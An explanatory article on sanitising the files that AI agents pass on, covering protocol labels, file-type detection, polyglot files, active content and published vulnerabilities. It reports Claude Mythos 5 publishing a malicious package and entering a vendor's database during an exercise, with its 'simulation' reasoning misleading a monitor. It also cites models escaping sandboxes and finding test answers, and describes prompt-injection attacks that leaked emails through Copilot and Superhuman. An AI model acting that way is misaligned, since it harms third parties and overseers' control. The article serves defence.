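# Sanitising the files and messages that AI agents pass to each other and to people

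## What agents hand over and how it can do harm

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter and a file system. Besides replying in chat, agents often write reports, fill in spreadsheets, draw charts, package code and leave notes for other agents that take over the work. Sanitising this output means removing or neutralising anything in it that could harm the person or machine that opens it. Mail administrators and browser makers have dealt with files from strangers for decades, so most of what engineers know about the subject predates agents. Agents change who makes the files and how often software opens them with nobody watching.

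An artifact is anything an agent produces and passes on for a person or program to open, such as a file, a message, a web page or a bundle of files. The consumer is whatever opens it. When a manager opens a PDF, the consumer is, strictly, the PDF reader, which starts processing the file before the manager has read any of it, so careful reading comes too late to prevent harm caused by opening the file. A consumer can also be a program that runs unattended, such as a payroll system that imports a table of working hours from an agent every night. It can also be another agent, such as a coding agent that acts on notes a planning agent left in the project folder. This last case adds a hazard, because a language model may take a sentence in a note as an instruction, whereas a payroll system handles text as data.

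Several pieces of software often read the same artifact. For example, a company's analyst agent might review quarterly sales and pack five files into a ZIP archive: a PDF report, a spreadsheet with the figures, a chart in SVG (an image format that describes shapes in text), a note in Markdown (plain text with marks for headings and links) and the Python script that calculated the numbers. It sends the archive to a reviewer agent, which unpacks it, reads the note, reruns the script and forwards everything to a manager. The manager opens the report in a PDF reader, the figures in a spreadsheet program and the chart in a browser. At least six pieces of software have then read some part of this ordinary delivery: the unpacking tool, the reviewer agent, the Python interpreter and the manager's three applications.

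### Labels in agent protocols

Agents usually pass files to each other through a protocol, an agreed message format that includes a place for a label stating the file's type. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's first stable version dates from March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations now support it. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client sees a card describing that agent, a task number and the task's states, but not the tools, memory or plan behind the work. A receiver therefore has little to judge a file by besides its contents and label.

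The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an artifact as the output of a task, made up of one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one of the following: text, a file's raw bytes, a web address for a file, or structured data. The sending agent can also describe the part in two optional fields, "filename" and "mediaType". A media type, also known as a MIME type, is a short standard name for a data format, such as image/png or application/json.

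The specification's only advice on whether a receiver may believe the label is a line under general good practice that agents "SHOULD" sanitise or validate file content types and reject unexpected ones. In documents of this kind, MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. Encryption in production is a MUST. So is validating file addresses, because a server that doesn't check them could fetch an internal page on an attacker's behalf. Checking the file type is only a SHOULD, and the specification gives no method for it. A developer could arguably satisfy it by comparing the label with a list of expected labels, without inspecting the file's contents.

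The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, works in much the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lets a server attach a media type to a file it offers and mark the file as meant for the user, the AI assistant or both. Its five security rules cover addresses, access controls, the encoding of binary data, permissions and file paths. None calls for the client to compare the label with the content.

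MCP is currently much stricter about icons, the small pictures a server can supply for menus, than about files. Its guidance for developers is to treat an icon's media type as advisory, detect the real type from the file's opening bytes, reject any mismatch, keep a strict list of permitted image types and beware of SVG files that contain JavaScript. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already classed icon bytes as untrusted input. The same precautions would make sense for reports and spreadsheets.

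Cryptographic signatures do not make these exchanges safe. An A2A agent can sign its card so that a client can verify that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare points out that a valid signature does not show whether the organisation behind the key should be trusted with work. The signature also covers only the card. The artifact object in the A2A specification has no signature field, and a signed file could be just as harmful as an unsigned one. The notice in *Agent2Agent (A2A) Samples*, a collection of demonstration code, is blunter than the specification and states that developers should treat everything from an outside agent, including artifacts, as untrusted input.

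### Formats, parsers and active content

A label matters because it often determines which program opens the file, and the harm happens inside that program. A file format is a set of rules for arranging bytes so that software can recover a page, a picture or a table from them. The parser is the part of a program that applies those rules and turns the bytes into a structure the program can use. Every consumer contains at least one parser, and usually several. If a parser has a programming error, a file that breaks the format's rules in a particular way can crash it or give an attacker control.

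Many files can do damage without such an error because their format allows active content, which is any part of a file that makes the consumer run code, fetch something or change a setting. JavaScript inside the SVG chart is active content, and so is the entire Python script. A file's label doesn't show whether an SVG contains a script, since the file extension and media type are the same either way, and both versions are valid SVG.

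The usual first defence is an allowlist, which permits certain file types and refuses all others. It works well against unexpected types, such as a Windows program in a folder meant only for images. It does little for the sales archive, because the manager wants a PDF, a spreadsheet, an SVG, a Markdown note and a Python script. All five types must be allowed, so all five files pass, whatever they contain. A polyglot file, which is valid in two formats at once, can even pass the check as one type and open as another. An allowlist does more when it applies to the elements within a file, for example by allowing the lines and text of an SVG but refusing its scripts. That requires software that can parse the file, which is much more work than checking its type.

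### Three sources of danger

An agent can do its job as expected and still pass on a hostile file that somebody else made. The analyst agent might download a supplier's price list and add it to the archive unchanged. This in effect hides where the file came from, because the manager receives it from a colleague's trusted system. If the same file had arrived in an email from an unknown sender, a filter would have checked it and the manager would have been more suspicious.

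An outsider can also steer the agent into producing the harmful artifact. Such attacks exploit a weakness that OWASP, a software-security non-profit, includes in its list of language-model risks as *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The entry covers applications that pass a model's output to other components without enough validation or sanitisation. OWASP reasons that people can control a model's output through its input, so connecting the model to a component gives them indirect access to that component. In one of its scenarios, a company uses a model to write marketing emails, and an attacker manipulates the model into including JavaScript, which runs in the mail programs of recipients whose software is vulnerable. In others, model output goes straight into a command line or a database query.

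OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance, which concerns people who trust the accuracy of a model's output too much. The distinction is useful for artifacts because a report with hostile active content does harm when the manager opens it, even if every figure is right, whereas a wrong sales figure does harm when the manager believes it. OWASP's main advice is to treat the model as any other user and to validate its output before it reaches other systems. For text that goes into a web page, the well-understood method is to encode the text so that the browser displays it and does not execute it. A finished spreadsheet or PDF has no comparable one-step encoding, so files need the heavier methods described below.

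The third source of danger is the agent's pursuit of its own task, with no hostile outsider involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes the clearest case. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the player must retrieve a secret from a target machine. Anthropic's partner in the evaluation was the firm Irregular, according to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get a phone number to register an email address, then found a disposable email provider that had not been blocked by PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a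 malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database.

The setting was extreme, since the exercise called for an attack and the model ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found no attempt by the model to hide its actions and no goal beyond the exercise. It describes the model's conduct as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards concluding that the internet was a simulation. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

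Two details matter more for handling artifacts than those rates. The package was valid enough for PyPI to accept it and fifteen systems to install it, so a check on its type would have found nothing wrong. Mythos 5 also stated repeatedly in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a monitor that reads such reasoning over the transcript, the monitor missed the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

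Less dramatic cases occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It also says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. An agent with that habit, asked for a spreadsheet that updates itself, might well add a macro or a link to an outside server that its user would have refused.

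### Four responses to a suspect file

A recipient can seldom tell from a file's bytes which of these histories it has, so a defence that depends on knowing the sender's intentions is at a disadvantage.

A detection scanner compares a file with known malicious samples, or looks for suspicious features and behaviour, then either blocks the file or lets it through unchanged. The main advantage is that harmless files keep all their content. Comparison with known samples works best on a hostile file that an outsider has already sent to many people. It is much less useful against a file that an agent has just written and that exists nowhere else.

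Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) takes a file apart and builds a new one from only the approved content, whether or not the original was malicious. A rebuilt spreadsheet is still a spreadsheet with its figures in place, but it may lose its macros or external links, depending on the settings. Flattening goes further and converts the file into a much simpler format, such as page images or plain text, in which active content cannot survive. Both methods can reduce fidelity, meaning how far the new file keeps the look, data and functions of the old one. A PDF report converted to page images loses little apart from links and searchable text, but a manager cannot change an assumption in a picture of a spreadsheet and see the total update.

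Isolation leaves the file unchanged but opens or runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to anything else. Anthropic's article describes the aim as "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can steal them, whether the trouble comes from a user, an attacker or the model itself. Isolation therefore suits a consumer who cannot tell which of the three is the source. But the boundary must actually exist, and Mythos 5 reached PyPI because somebody had misconfigured one.

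No single one of these responses will work for the whole sales archive. The PDF report can be flattened, and the spreadsheet and the chart are good candidates for rebuilding. The reviewer agent asked for code that runs, so the Python script can't be flattened or rebuilt and needs a sandbox instead. Flattening the Markdown note would not protect the reviewer agent, because the agent reads the words and flattening would leave any instructions in them intact. The note is already close to plain text, and without its links it would pose little risk to a browser or a PDF reader.

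## How software decides a file's type, and how polyglot files defeat it

A malware scanner, a CDR product and a manager's laptop must each decide a file's type before doing anything else with it, because the type determines which parser runs. The file's bytes never establish its type for certain. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the need for identification tools to the lack of a built-in format marker that a receiver can trust. Software therefore infers the type from clues, nearly all of which come from whoever made or sent the file.

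### The evidence for a file's type

The simplest clue to a file's type is its extension, the letters after the last dot in its name. Windows uses it by default to choose the program that opens the file. The sender chooses the extension, and anyone who handles the file later can change it without changing the contents. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) tested 36 antivirus scanners and found that all of them ignored the extension and inspected the contents. The recipient's computer still uses the extension, so it and the scanner can identify the same file as different types even when both work as designed.

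The sender sets a file's declared type, such as the "mediaType" field in an A2A message, and can easily falsify it. Even honest declarations can be inconsistent. Fratantonio and colleagues point out that XML has two correct media types, that the name for Markdown has changed over the years, and that two versions of the same identification tool gave different media types for an ordinary Windows program. A receiver that requires the declared and detected types to match exactly will probably reject some harmless files.

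Inspecting a file's contents is more reliable than trusting its name. Many formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, called a signature or magic number. The Unix command "file" compares a file with a large catalogue of signatures, and renaming the file doesn't change the result. But the sender controls the opening bytes as well as the name. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, a study from the security company CrowdStrike, consider signatures inappropriate for security work because an attacker can easily change them.

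Signatures also do little for text formats such as CSV or Python, which have no fixed opening. Researchers usually report this kind of accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a tool's positive verdicts that are right: of the files it called PDFs, how many were PDFs. Recall is the share of real cases that it found: of all the PDFs, how many it called PDFs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

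F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and stays close to the lower of the two. A tool that never wrongly labels a file as a PDF but finds only one PDF in ten has a precision of 100%, a recall of 10% and an F1 of 18%. In a test by Fratantonio and colleagues on 1.2 million files, the "file" tool averaged an F1 of 96% on the binary formats it supports and 68% on the text formats. It labelled one snippet of JavaScript as plain text until the testers removed the spaces around an equals sign.

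Some formats share a signature, so identification tools also check a file's structure. For example, Word documents, Excel workbooks and Java archives (JAR files, which package Java programs) are all ZIP archives. *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2022) explains that the "file" tool tells a JAR from a plain ZIP by looking for a manifest, a particular file inside the archive. A sender can still fake the structure, though this takes more work than faking a few opening bytes. A polyglot file passes the check without faking anything, because both of its formats must work and its structure is therefore genuine.

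Google's Magika replaces hand-written rules with a small neural network. The version in the 2024 paper reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file and calculates a probability for each type it supports. If no type reaches its confidence threshold, Magika returns a generic "text" or "unknown". Google trained this version on 24 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub and from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of scanners. It averaged an F1 of 99% over 113 types. Gmail and Google Drive use Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week, partly to choose a specialised malware scanner for each one.

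The first stable version of Magika came out in November 2025. It covers more than 200 file types, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). Where real samples were scarce, Google used its Gemini model to translate existing files from one format to another and trained Magika on the results. The project page, Google's *Magika*, reports an average accuracy of about 99% on Google's own test set.

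Nandan and colleagues got lower figures when they ran Magika 1.0.1 on text files, mostly source code. It averaged an F1 of 91%, against 98% for their own model, LABELER. The table gives both groups' F1 scores for some formats that agents often produce. The groups used different test files, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

| Format | "file", tested by Fratantonio and colleagues | First Magika, same test | Magika 1.0.1, tested by Nandan and colleagues | LABELER, same test |
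|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 58% | 94% | 63% | 94% |
| CSV | 75% | 99% | 84% | 94% |
| XML | 31% | 99% | 89% | 99% |
| Python | 94% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Plain text | 17% | 84% | 31% | 79% |

Each group's own tool did best, but it was tested on files from the same sources as its training data, so neither set of results is a neutral estimate. The poor figures for plain text are partly due to the test files, since text files on GitHub often contain pieces of code. Weakness on HTML is more worrying because, unlike a plain table of figures, a web page can carry scripts.

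A sender can still mislead a machine-learning detector such as Magika, because the sender writes every byte it reads. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes to a malicious file could mislead Magika and so change which scanner Gmail chose. Google then put a hardened version into Gmail. Magika also reports only one type per file, which is not enough for a polyglot. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could craft such a file and leave the problem to future work.

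### How one file can be valid in two formats

A forged file makes a tool report the wrong type, whereas a tool can correctly identify one of a polyglot file's types and still miss another.

The security researcher Ange Albertini, in *Mitra and Mocky*, describes the basic idea of polyglot files as making space for foreign data that parsers ignore. Programs that open ZIP archives work from an index at the end of the file, so other data can come before the archive without breaking it. Image viewers tend to ignore whatever follows the picture. Many formats allow comments, which programs skip when they display the file, and some contain padding, which only brings a section up to a standard size. The official PDF documentation requires the PDF marker at the start of the file, but PDF readers commonly accept one that comes a little later.

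This leniency is often useful because people want a slightly damaged file to open. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, is flexible by design so that hospital staff can combine several kinds of image in one file. Koch and colleagues note that its designers expected people to have legitimate reasons to make files that were valid as both DICOM and TIFF, a common image format. So a polyglot is not always a sign of an attack.

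Albertini sorts polyglots into four arrangements by where the second file sits. A stack puts it after the end of the first file, a parasite puts it in the first file's comments, and a cavity puts it in the first file's padding. In a zipper, each file sits inside the other's comments.

Zippers and cavities need unusual pairs of formats. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that only DICOM could form a zipper among the common formats it tested. The reports of real attacks collected in the paper mostly describe stacks and parasites.

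The program that opens a polyglot file determines which of its formats takes effect. Suppose an allowlist admits images and an agent delivers a file that is both a JPEG and a Java archive. The type check correctly identifies it as a JPEG, the allowlist admits it as intended, and the picture looks normal in an image viewer. The file does harm only if something later opens it with Java, which the type check cannot detect in advance.

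### A signed document with two contents

A polyglot can do damage without malicious code. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (Popescu, 2012) describes a company's finance director who prepares a contract for 100,000 euros. The file is both a valid PDF and a valid TIFF image, and the image shows the same contract with the amount changed to 1 million euros. The chief executive opens the PDF, sees 100,000 euros and signs the file digitally. The finance director then changes the file's extension from PDF to TIFF. The renamed file opens in an image viewer, which shows the contract for 1 million euros, and the signature still verifies.

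The signature still verifies after the file is renamed because it covers only the file's bytes, which don't include its name. Signing software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of those bytes, and encrypts it with the signer's private key. If anybody alters a byte, the hash no longer matches and verification fails. A valid signature proves that the chief executive approved this sequence of bytes, but it doesn't specify which format to read them in.

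The technique is known as the Dalí attack, after the painter. Its first version combined an image with a web page, which would look out of place in most offices. Popescu adapted it to PDF and TIFF because companies and governments exchange files in both formats every day.

He proposes several remedies. One is to include the file's name or media type in the signed container, so that verification fails if someone renames the file. Another is to rewrite the document before anybody signs it, which leaves no room for a second file. Adobe's signing software already did this. The first remedy also matters for agent protocols, because a developer signing A2A artifacts would need the signature to cover the filename and media type as well as the file's bytes.

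### Polyglots and malware scanners

Malware scanners usually choose their tests by file type, because running every test on every file would take too long. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov found that the open-source scanner ClamAV made this choice by working down an ordered list of signatures and stopping at the first match, so it did not check whether a file had a second type. They then made a file that was valid as both a TAR archive and a ZIP archive, with a test virus in the ZIP part. Of the 36 scanners they tested, 20 missed the virus, although these 20 recognised it in an ordinary file. Checking every file against every format would have helped, but Jana and Shmatikov thought it would take too long.

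Commercial products were no better several years later. In 2019 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested four leading malware detection products. The test files included 199 malicious polyglots, each valid as both a JPEG image and a Java archive. The company Assured Information Security had made them while playing the part of an attacker. All four products missed all 199. Koch and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory, could not see inside the products. Their best explanation is that the products treated the files as images and never examined the Java part. That would fit the result, since a product that examined the Java code would normally catch at least a few.

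The test is now seven years old, and the vendors may have fixed the problem. But Kaspersky, which sells such products, warns in *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) that if a file begins like a harmless type and has a matching extension, it will probably not be analysed more deeply.

To find out how attackers use polyglots, Koch and colleagues searched public threat reports, general search engines and security feeds between November 2022 and January 2023. Many reports describe a polyglot without calling it one, so the team searched for "combined" and "contained" as well as "polyglot". They read the results by hand and excluded pictures with hidden data that only another piece of the malware could decode, since no standard program would recognise that data as a file. They then used the file hashes in the reports to fetch samples from two online malware collections. This gave them 30 distinct samples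 and 15 attack chains, which are the sequences of steps that take an attacker from a first email or download to control of a machine.

Sixteen of the 30 samples combined an image with something else, usually a script or a web-server program. Ten others came from two closely related malware families, both of which attached a script to a Windows program file. In another case, criminals spreading the banking malware IcedID sent victims a Windows help file. Opening it displayed a harmless help window, while in the background Windows opened the same file again as a small web application, which launched the malware.

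The survey shows that well-known attackers use polyglots, but not how often, because it covers only attacks that somebody noticed, analysed and published. A polyglot that escaped every scanner would be the least likely to appear. Kaspersky has since collected more examples, including a file that most scanners detected as a PDF. It had a DOC extension, so Microsoft Office opened it as a Word document containing malicious macros (small programs inside a document). The scanners relied on the file's contents and the victim's computer relied on its name, both of which the attacker had chosen.

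*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025) lists web interfaces to generative AI among the systems at risk, because they rely on identifying a file's format to decide how to handle it safely. An agent that accepts attachments and passes them on has the same weakness.

### How well detectors find polyglots

Koch and colleagues also tested whether software can detect these files. They collected harmless files in 13 formats from GitHub and combined them into 32 kinds of polyglot, using the formats and arrangements from the survey. They left out malicious files so that a detector trained on the collection would learn to recognise a second format rather than malicious code.

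Each tool had to detect whether a file was a polyglot and identify every format in it. The best existing tool for detection was PolyFile, from the security company Trail of Bits, with an F1 of 93.32%. The best for identifying formats was Polydet, with 83.74%. The laboratory's own detector, PolyConv, scored 99.20% and 99.47% respectively. The existing tools had fairly high precision but low recall, so they missed many polyglots. PolyFile and Polydet both rely on the same signature library as "file", which labels JavaScript and PowerShell (a Windows scripting language) only as text.

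PolyConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes without first identifying its format. Koch and colleagues adapted it from MalConv, an earlier malware detector, and shortened the windows it examines from 512 bytes to 16 so that it could detect a short script inside a large image.

The F1 scores for the first task need some care because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that called every file a polyglot would have an F1 of about 97.7% on that set, higher than any of the existing tools. In a company's email, ordinary files far outnumber polyglots, so false alarms become the main problem. PolyConv's F1 of 99.20% would be consistent with no false alarms at all, or with false alarms on as many as a third of the ordinary files. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks polyglots above ordinary files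 across all cut-offs, is more reassuring. PolyConv's was 0.99998, where random guessing would give about 0.955.

MalConv did almost as well after training on the same files, scoring 0.99989. This suggests that the training data mattered more than the changes to the network, so it is important to know how the models handle polyglots that the training data did not include.

### New combinations

The test gives only a partial answer. Koch and colleagues kept the original files for training and testing separate, so PolyConv could not succeed by memorising particular pictures or scripts. But the same tool produced the polyglots in both sets, from the same formats and by the same methods. The scores therefore measure how well PolyConv recognises new examples of familiar combinations, and give no direct evidence about unfamiliar ones. Koch and colleagues say they cannot guarantee good performance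 on other formats. They mention in particular Microsoft's modern Office formats, which often carry malware and had been little studied as parts of polyglots.

PolyConv responds to a telltale byte pattern wherever it occurs, so in theory it should notice a second file in an unexpected place, though Koch and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this. File size is a firmer limit, because PolyConv accepts only a certain amount of input and cannot read the rest of a very large file.

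Attackers also use combinations that are not in the collection. The survey ended in January 2023, and Kaspersky describes at least two cases that use pairs of formats the Oak Ridge tool for making polyglots does not cover. These are the PDF that opened as a Word document and a Windows program with a ZIP archive at its end. PolyConv might catch both, but the study did not test this, and Magika's results are a reason for caution. Magika's average fell from 99% in Google's test to 91% in CrowdStrike's, even though it supposedly supported the formats and nobody had tried to disguise the files.

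How a company should handle a polyglot depends on the setting. If a detector identifies all the formats, an email gateway can send the file to the scanner for each one. Koch and colleagues intend the version of PolyConv that identifies formats for this use. For files from agents, refusing polyglots seems a better default. A reporting agent has no ordinary reason to deliver a chart that is also a Java archive, and it can remake the chart if it is refused. A hospital that works with DICOM files would need an exception. Software developers might too, because Windows programs often have other files embedded in them, which may be why "file" reported several formats for some ordinary programs in the Oak Ridge test.

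For images, Koch and colleagues recommend rebuilding the file instead of relying on detection, and they wrote a tool named ImSan to do this. They would keep detectors for formats that are too complicated to rebuild reliably. They advise designers of new formats to require a signature at the first byte, leave no spare space, and check that padding and reserved fields contain only what they should. Two different signatures can't occupy the same position, so if every format followed the first rule, no file could be valid in two of them. Applying that rule to existing formats would break a huge number of files, including ZIP archives and DICOM scans, and they consider it impractical.

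## Text and data formats that run when opened

A receiver that refuses polyglots and mislabelled files will still accept many files that can act when opened. Even a perfect type detector would let through the sales archive's SVG chart with a script inside it, because the file really is an SVG.

The table covers the formats of this kind that agents often produce. Its last column matters to anyone who wants to clean files instead of refusing them, because removing the script from a chart leaves it usable, but a build file is usually worthless without its commands.

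| Format | What triggers the action | What the consumer does | What remains without the active part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML page | Opening it in a browser | Runs scripts; fetches pictures, fonts and styles | Text and layout, but no interactive charts |
| SVG image | Opening it directly in a browser | Runs scripts; fetches outside resources | The drawing, without interaction |
| Markdown note | Displaying it in a viewer that converts it to HTML | Fetches remote pictures; may run scripts in embedded HTML | Almost everything |
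| Spreadsheet formulas | Entering or recalculating a formula | Contacts a web address, which can include data from cells | Figures and ordinary calculations, but no live data |
| Notebook | Opening it once trusted, or running its cells | Runs scripts in saved results, or the code itself | Text, code to read and static results |
| Project settings | Opening the project or saving the file | Starts a program that the file names | Preferences such as fonts and spacing |
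| Build files | Installing, building or testing the project | Runs the commands or code in the file | Very little |
| Pickle file | Loading it in Python | Calls functions that the file names | All the model's weights, after conversion |

### Why an extension allowlist fails

Some text files can run code when opened, although people who write allowlists often regard text formats as the safe ones. "Text" means only that the bytes stand for characters a person could read in a simple editor, so web pages, Python scripts and JSON settings are all text. The media type doesn't show whether a file can contain code either. The official types for plain notes, web pages and JavaScript all begin with "text/", while SVG, which can contain JavaScript, comes under "image/". Whether anything runs depends on the program that opens the file. For example, Notepad displays the contents of a .py file, while the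 Python interpreter runs them.

Under the SVG standard, what a file can do depends on how software processes it. W3C's *Chapter 2*, which sets out what software must support, defines several processing modes. In "dynamic interactive" mode, a browser can run scripts, fetch outside resources and respond to clicks. In the two "secure" modes it can do none of these. W3C expects a browser to use its fullest mode when somebody opens an SVG directly, but requires a secure mode when a web page displays the same file as an image. Any script in the sales chart therefore runs when a manager double-clicks the file, but not when a colleague sees the chart as an image in a web report.

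Displaying an SVG chart as an image is a simple way for a receiver to disable its scripts without changing the file. The protection applies only while the file stays in the page, so the script can run if somebody saves the chart and opens the saved copy.

Email attackers rely on people opening the file directly. In June 2026, *New Wave Of Phishing Emails with SVG Files* (Mertens, 2026) described attachments that contained no picture, only a script that sent the browser to a phishing page. They worked because Windows opens SVG files in the browser by default. The attackers labelled the script with a less familiar official name for JavaScript, probably to get past tools that search for the usual one. A filter that keeps only known shapes and text would have removed the script whatever its label.

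Kaseya's *Fake voicemails, real malware* describes a larger campaign, in which the company's INKY product flagged 26,589 emails at 5,527 organisations between 1 June and 4 August 2026. Each email posed as a voicemail notice and carried an SVG whose script contacted a remote server for the next stage, typically a fake login page. The senders falsely declared the attachments as text/plain, so a scanner that trusted the declaration would have treated a script as plain text. Kaseya says that INKY caught every message, but it counted only the messages INKY caught, so the number missed is unknown. Its comparison with Microsoft's spam filter, which scored 75% of the same emails as not spam, is a little more informative, though Kaseya sells the competing product.

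### Web pages that fetch without a script

A browser can run an HTML page's scripts as soon as it opens the page. Even if the scripts are removed, the browser can still fetch pictures, fonts and style sheets from other servers. Each request includes the item's full address, which was chosen by whoever wrote the page. If that address contains a customer's name or a sales total, the server receives that information even if the item doesn't exist.

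Microsoft 365 Copilot had this problem after it gained a feature that displays HTML inside the chat. Microsoft's filter removed image elements but left style rules, which can fetch background pictures and fonts. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher's account of his conference talk, describes the resulting attack. A user opened a shared Word document that contained hidden instructions and typed "hi there". Copilot then looked up one of the user's emails, put its contents into the address of a font and displayed a page that used the font. When the browser requested the font, it sent the email's contents to the researcher's server.

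Copilot's pages also had a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a browser may load each kind of resource. The researcher found that the policy varied between the sites that host Copilot and was generally too permissive, especially for fonts. The preview did not open by default either, but Copilot opened it when the hidden instructions included a request to do so. He reported the problem (CVE-2026-24299) on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

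Microsoft's filter removed image elements, which was a reasonable response to the known leaks, but it failed because HTML has many other ways to fetch content. Allowing only a short list of harmless elements and styles is safer, but it would disable most functions of an agent's interactive dashboard. For such a page, the realistic choices are a static copy or an isolated browser.

### Markdown and remote pictures

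Markdown does nothing in a plain text editor, but a chat window or note viewer usually converts it to HTML, which gives it some of the risks of a web page. Pictures are the usual problem, because a note can refer to a picture by its web address and many viewers fetch it as soon as they display the note.

According to Embrace The Red, the first reports of AI chat products leaking data this way appeared in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the weakness, in Bing Chat, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT later released fixes too.

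A common remedy is to load pictures only from approved sites, but its safety depends on what those sites do with requests. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes an email assistant that allowed pictures from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent in an ordinary page request, the kind used to load a picture. An attacker's email could therefore make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman, the assistant's maker, fixed the problem quickly.

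Google and OpenAI have also tried loading an address automatically only if a search engine has already indexed it as public. An address containing a stolen email would not normally be in the index. Embrace The Red considers this worth copying, but warns that attackers can still leak small amounts of data. A simpler rule for a note in an archive, with almost no loss to the reader, is that the agent includes its pictures as files and the viewer refuses to load remote ones.

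Markdown can also contain ordinary HTML. Some viewers remove it, some display it as plain text and some pass it to the browser unchanged. OWASP recommends encoding a model's output and setting a strict content security policy. The coding agent OpenCode did neither.

### The OpenCode flaw

OpenCode is an open-source agent that programmers start from a terminal. Until January 2026 it also started a small web server on the programmer's computer. At the same local address, the server provided a web page for reading chats and an interface through which other software could control OpenCode and start any program on the machine. *Malicious website can execute commands on the local system* (2026), OpenCode's advisory as reprinted by CERT-Renater, the security team of the French research network, explains how this became the critical flaw CVE-2026-22813.

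OpenCode's web page converted the model's replies from Markdown and inserted any HTML in them directly into the page. It did not clean the HTML with DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes scripts, and had set no content security policy, so a script in a reply would run as part of the page. Browsers let a page communicate freely with the address it came from. That address also accepted commands, so anyone who controlled the text of a reply could run programs on the user's computer.

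An attacker could run a script in the page without influencing the model, because the page accepted a setting in its web address that made it load chats from a different server. The attacker could put an invented conversation on a server and persuade a programmer to click a link to the local page that included this setting. If OpenCode was running, the page would display the invented reply and run the script inside it.

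OpenCode closed this route on 9 January 2026, before disclosing the flaw on 12 January. The local page loaded some of its components from OpenCode's servers, so the developers could make it ignore the setting without users having to update. They also released version 1.1.10, which disables the web page and the control interface. The advisory mentions no change to the way the page handles HTML. OpenCode urged people to upgrade because any similar flaw in the page later would still affect older versions.

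OpenCode's advisory rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under the older version 3.1, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) rates it 9.6, while *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) from CERT.hr, Croatia's national security team, lists 6.1. GitLab and CERT.hr agree on how easily an attacker could reach the flaw but not on the damage. GitLab rates the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, while CERT.hr rates them as low, low and none. CERT.hr's ratings would suit a script that could only tamper with a web page, but this script could start programs, so the higher scores seem right.

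CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw's technical impact as total and judges that the attack can be automated, according to MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Malicious website can execute commands on the local system* (2026). As of 13 January, CISA had recorded a public demonstration but no real attacks.

The control interface was dangerous even without the unfiltered HTML. According to OSV's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026), the server accepted commands without a login, a separate flaw with a score of 8.8. The person who found it had emailed the developers on 17 November 2025 and received no reply. But a login might not have stopped the script in the chat page, since a page usually sends its requests with the user's login attached. Displaying replies at a separate address and refusing commands from it would have been a stronger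 barrier.

### Spreadsheet formulas

Excel saves ordinary workbooks as .xlsx and workbooks with macros as .xlsm, so an extension allowlist can exclude macros. It cannot exclude formulas, which ordinary workbooks need. Most formulas only calculate, but a few contact a server. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide from PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, lists IMAGE and WEBSERVICE in Excel, and IMPORTDATA and IMPORTXML in Google Sheets. Such a formula can also send the contents of other cells to the server by adding them to the address it requests.

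A CSV file contains only values separated by commas, but Excel treats a value that begins with an equals sign as a formula when it opens the file. A text editor, or a program that reads the values as data, does not run the formula.

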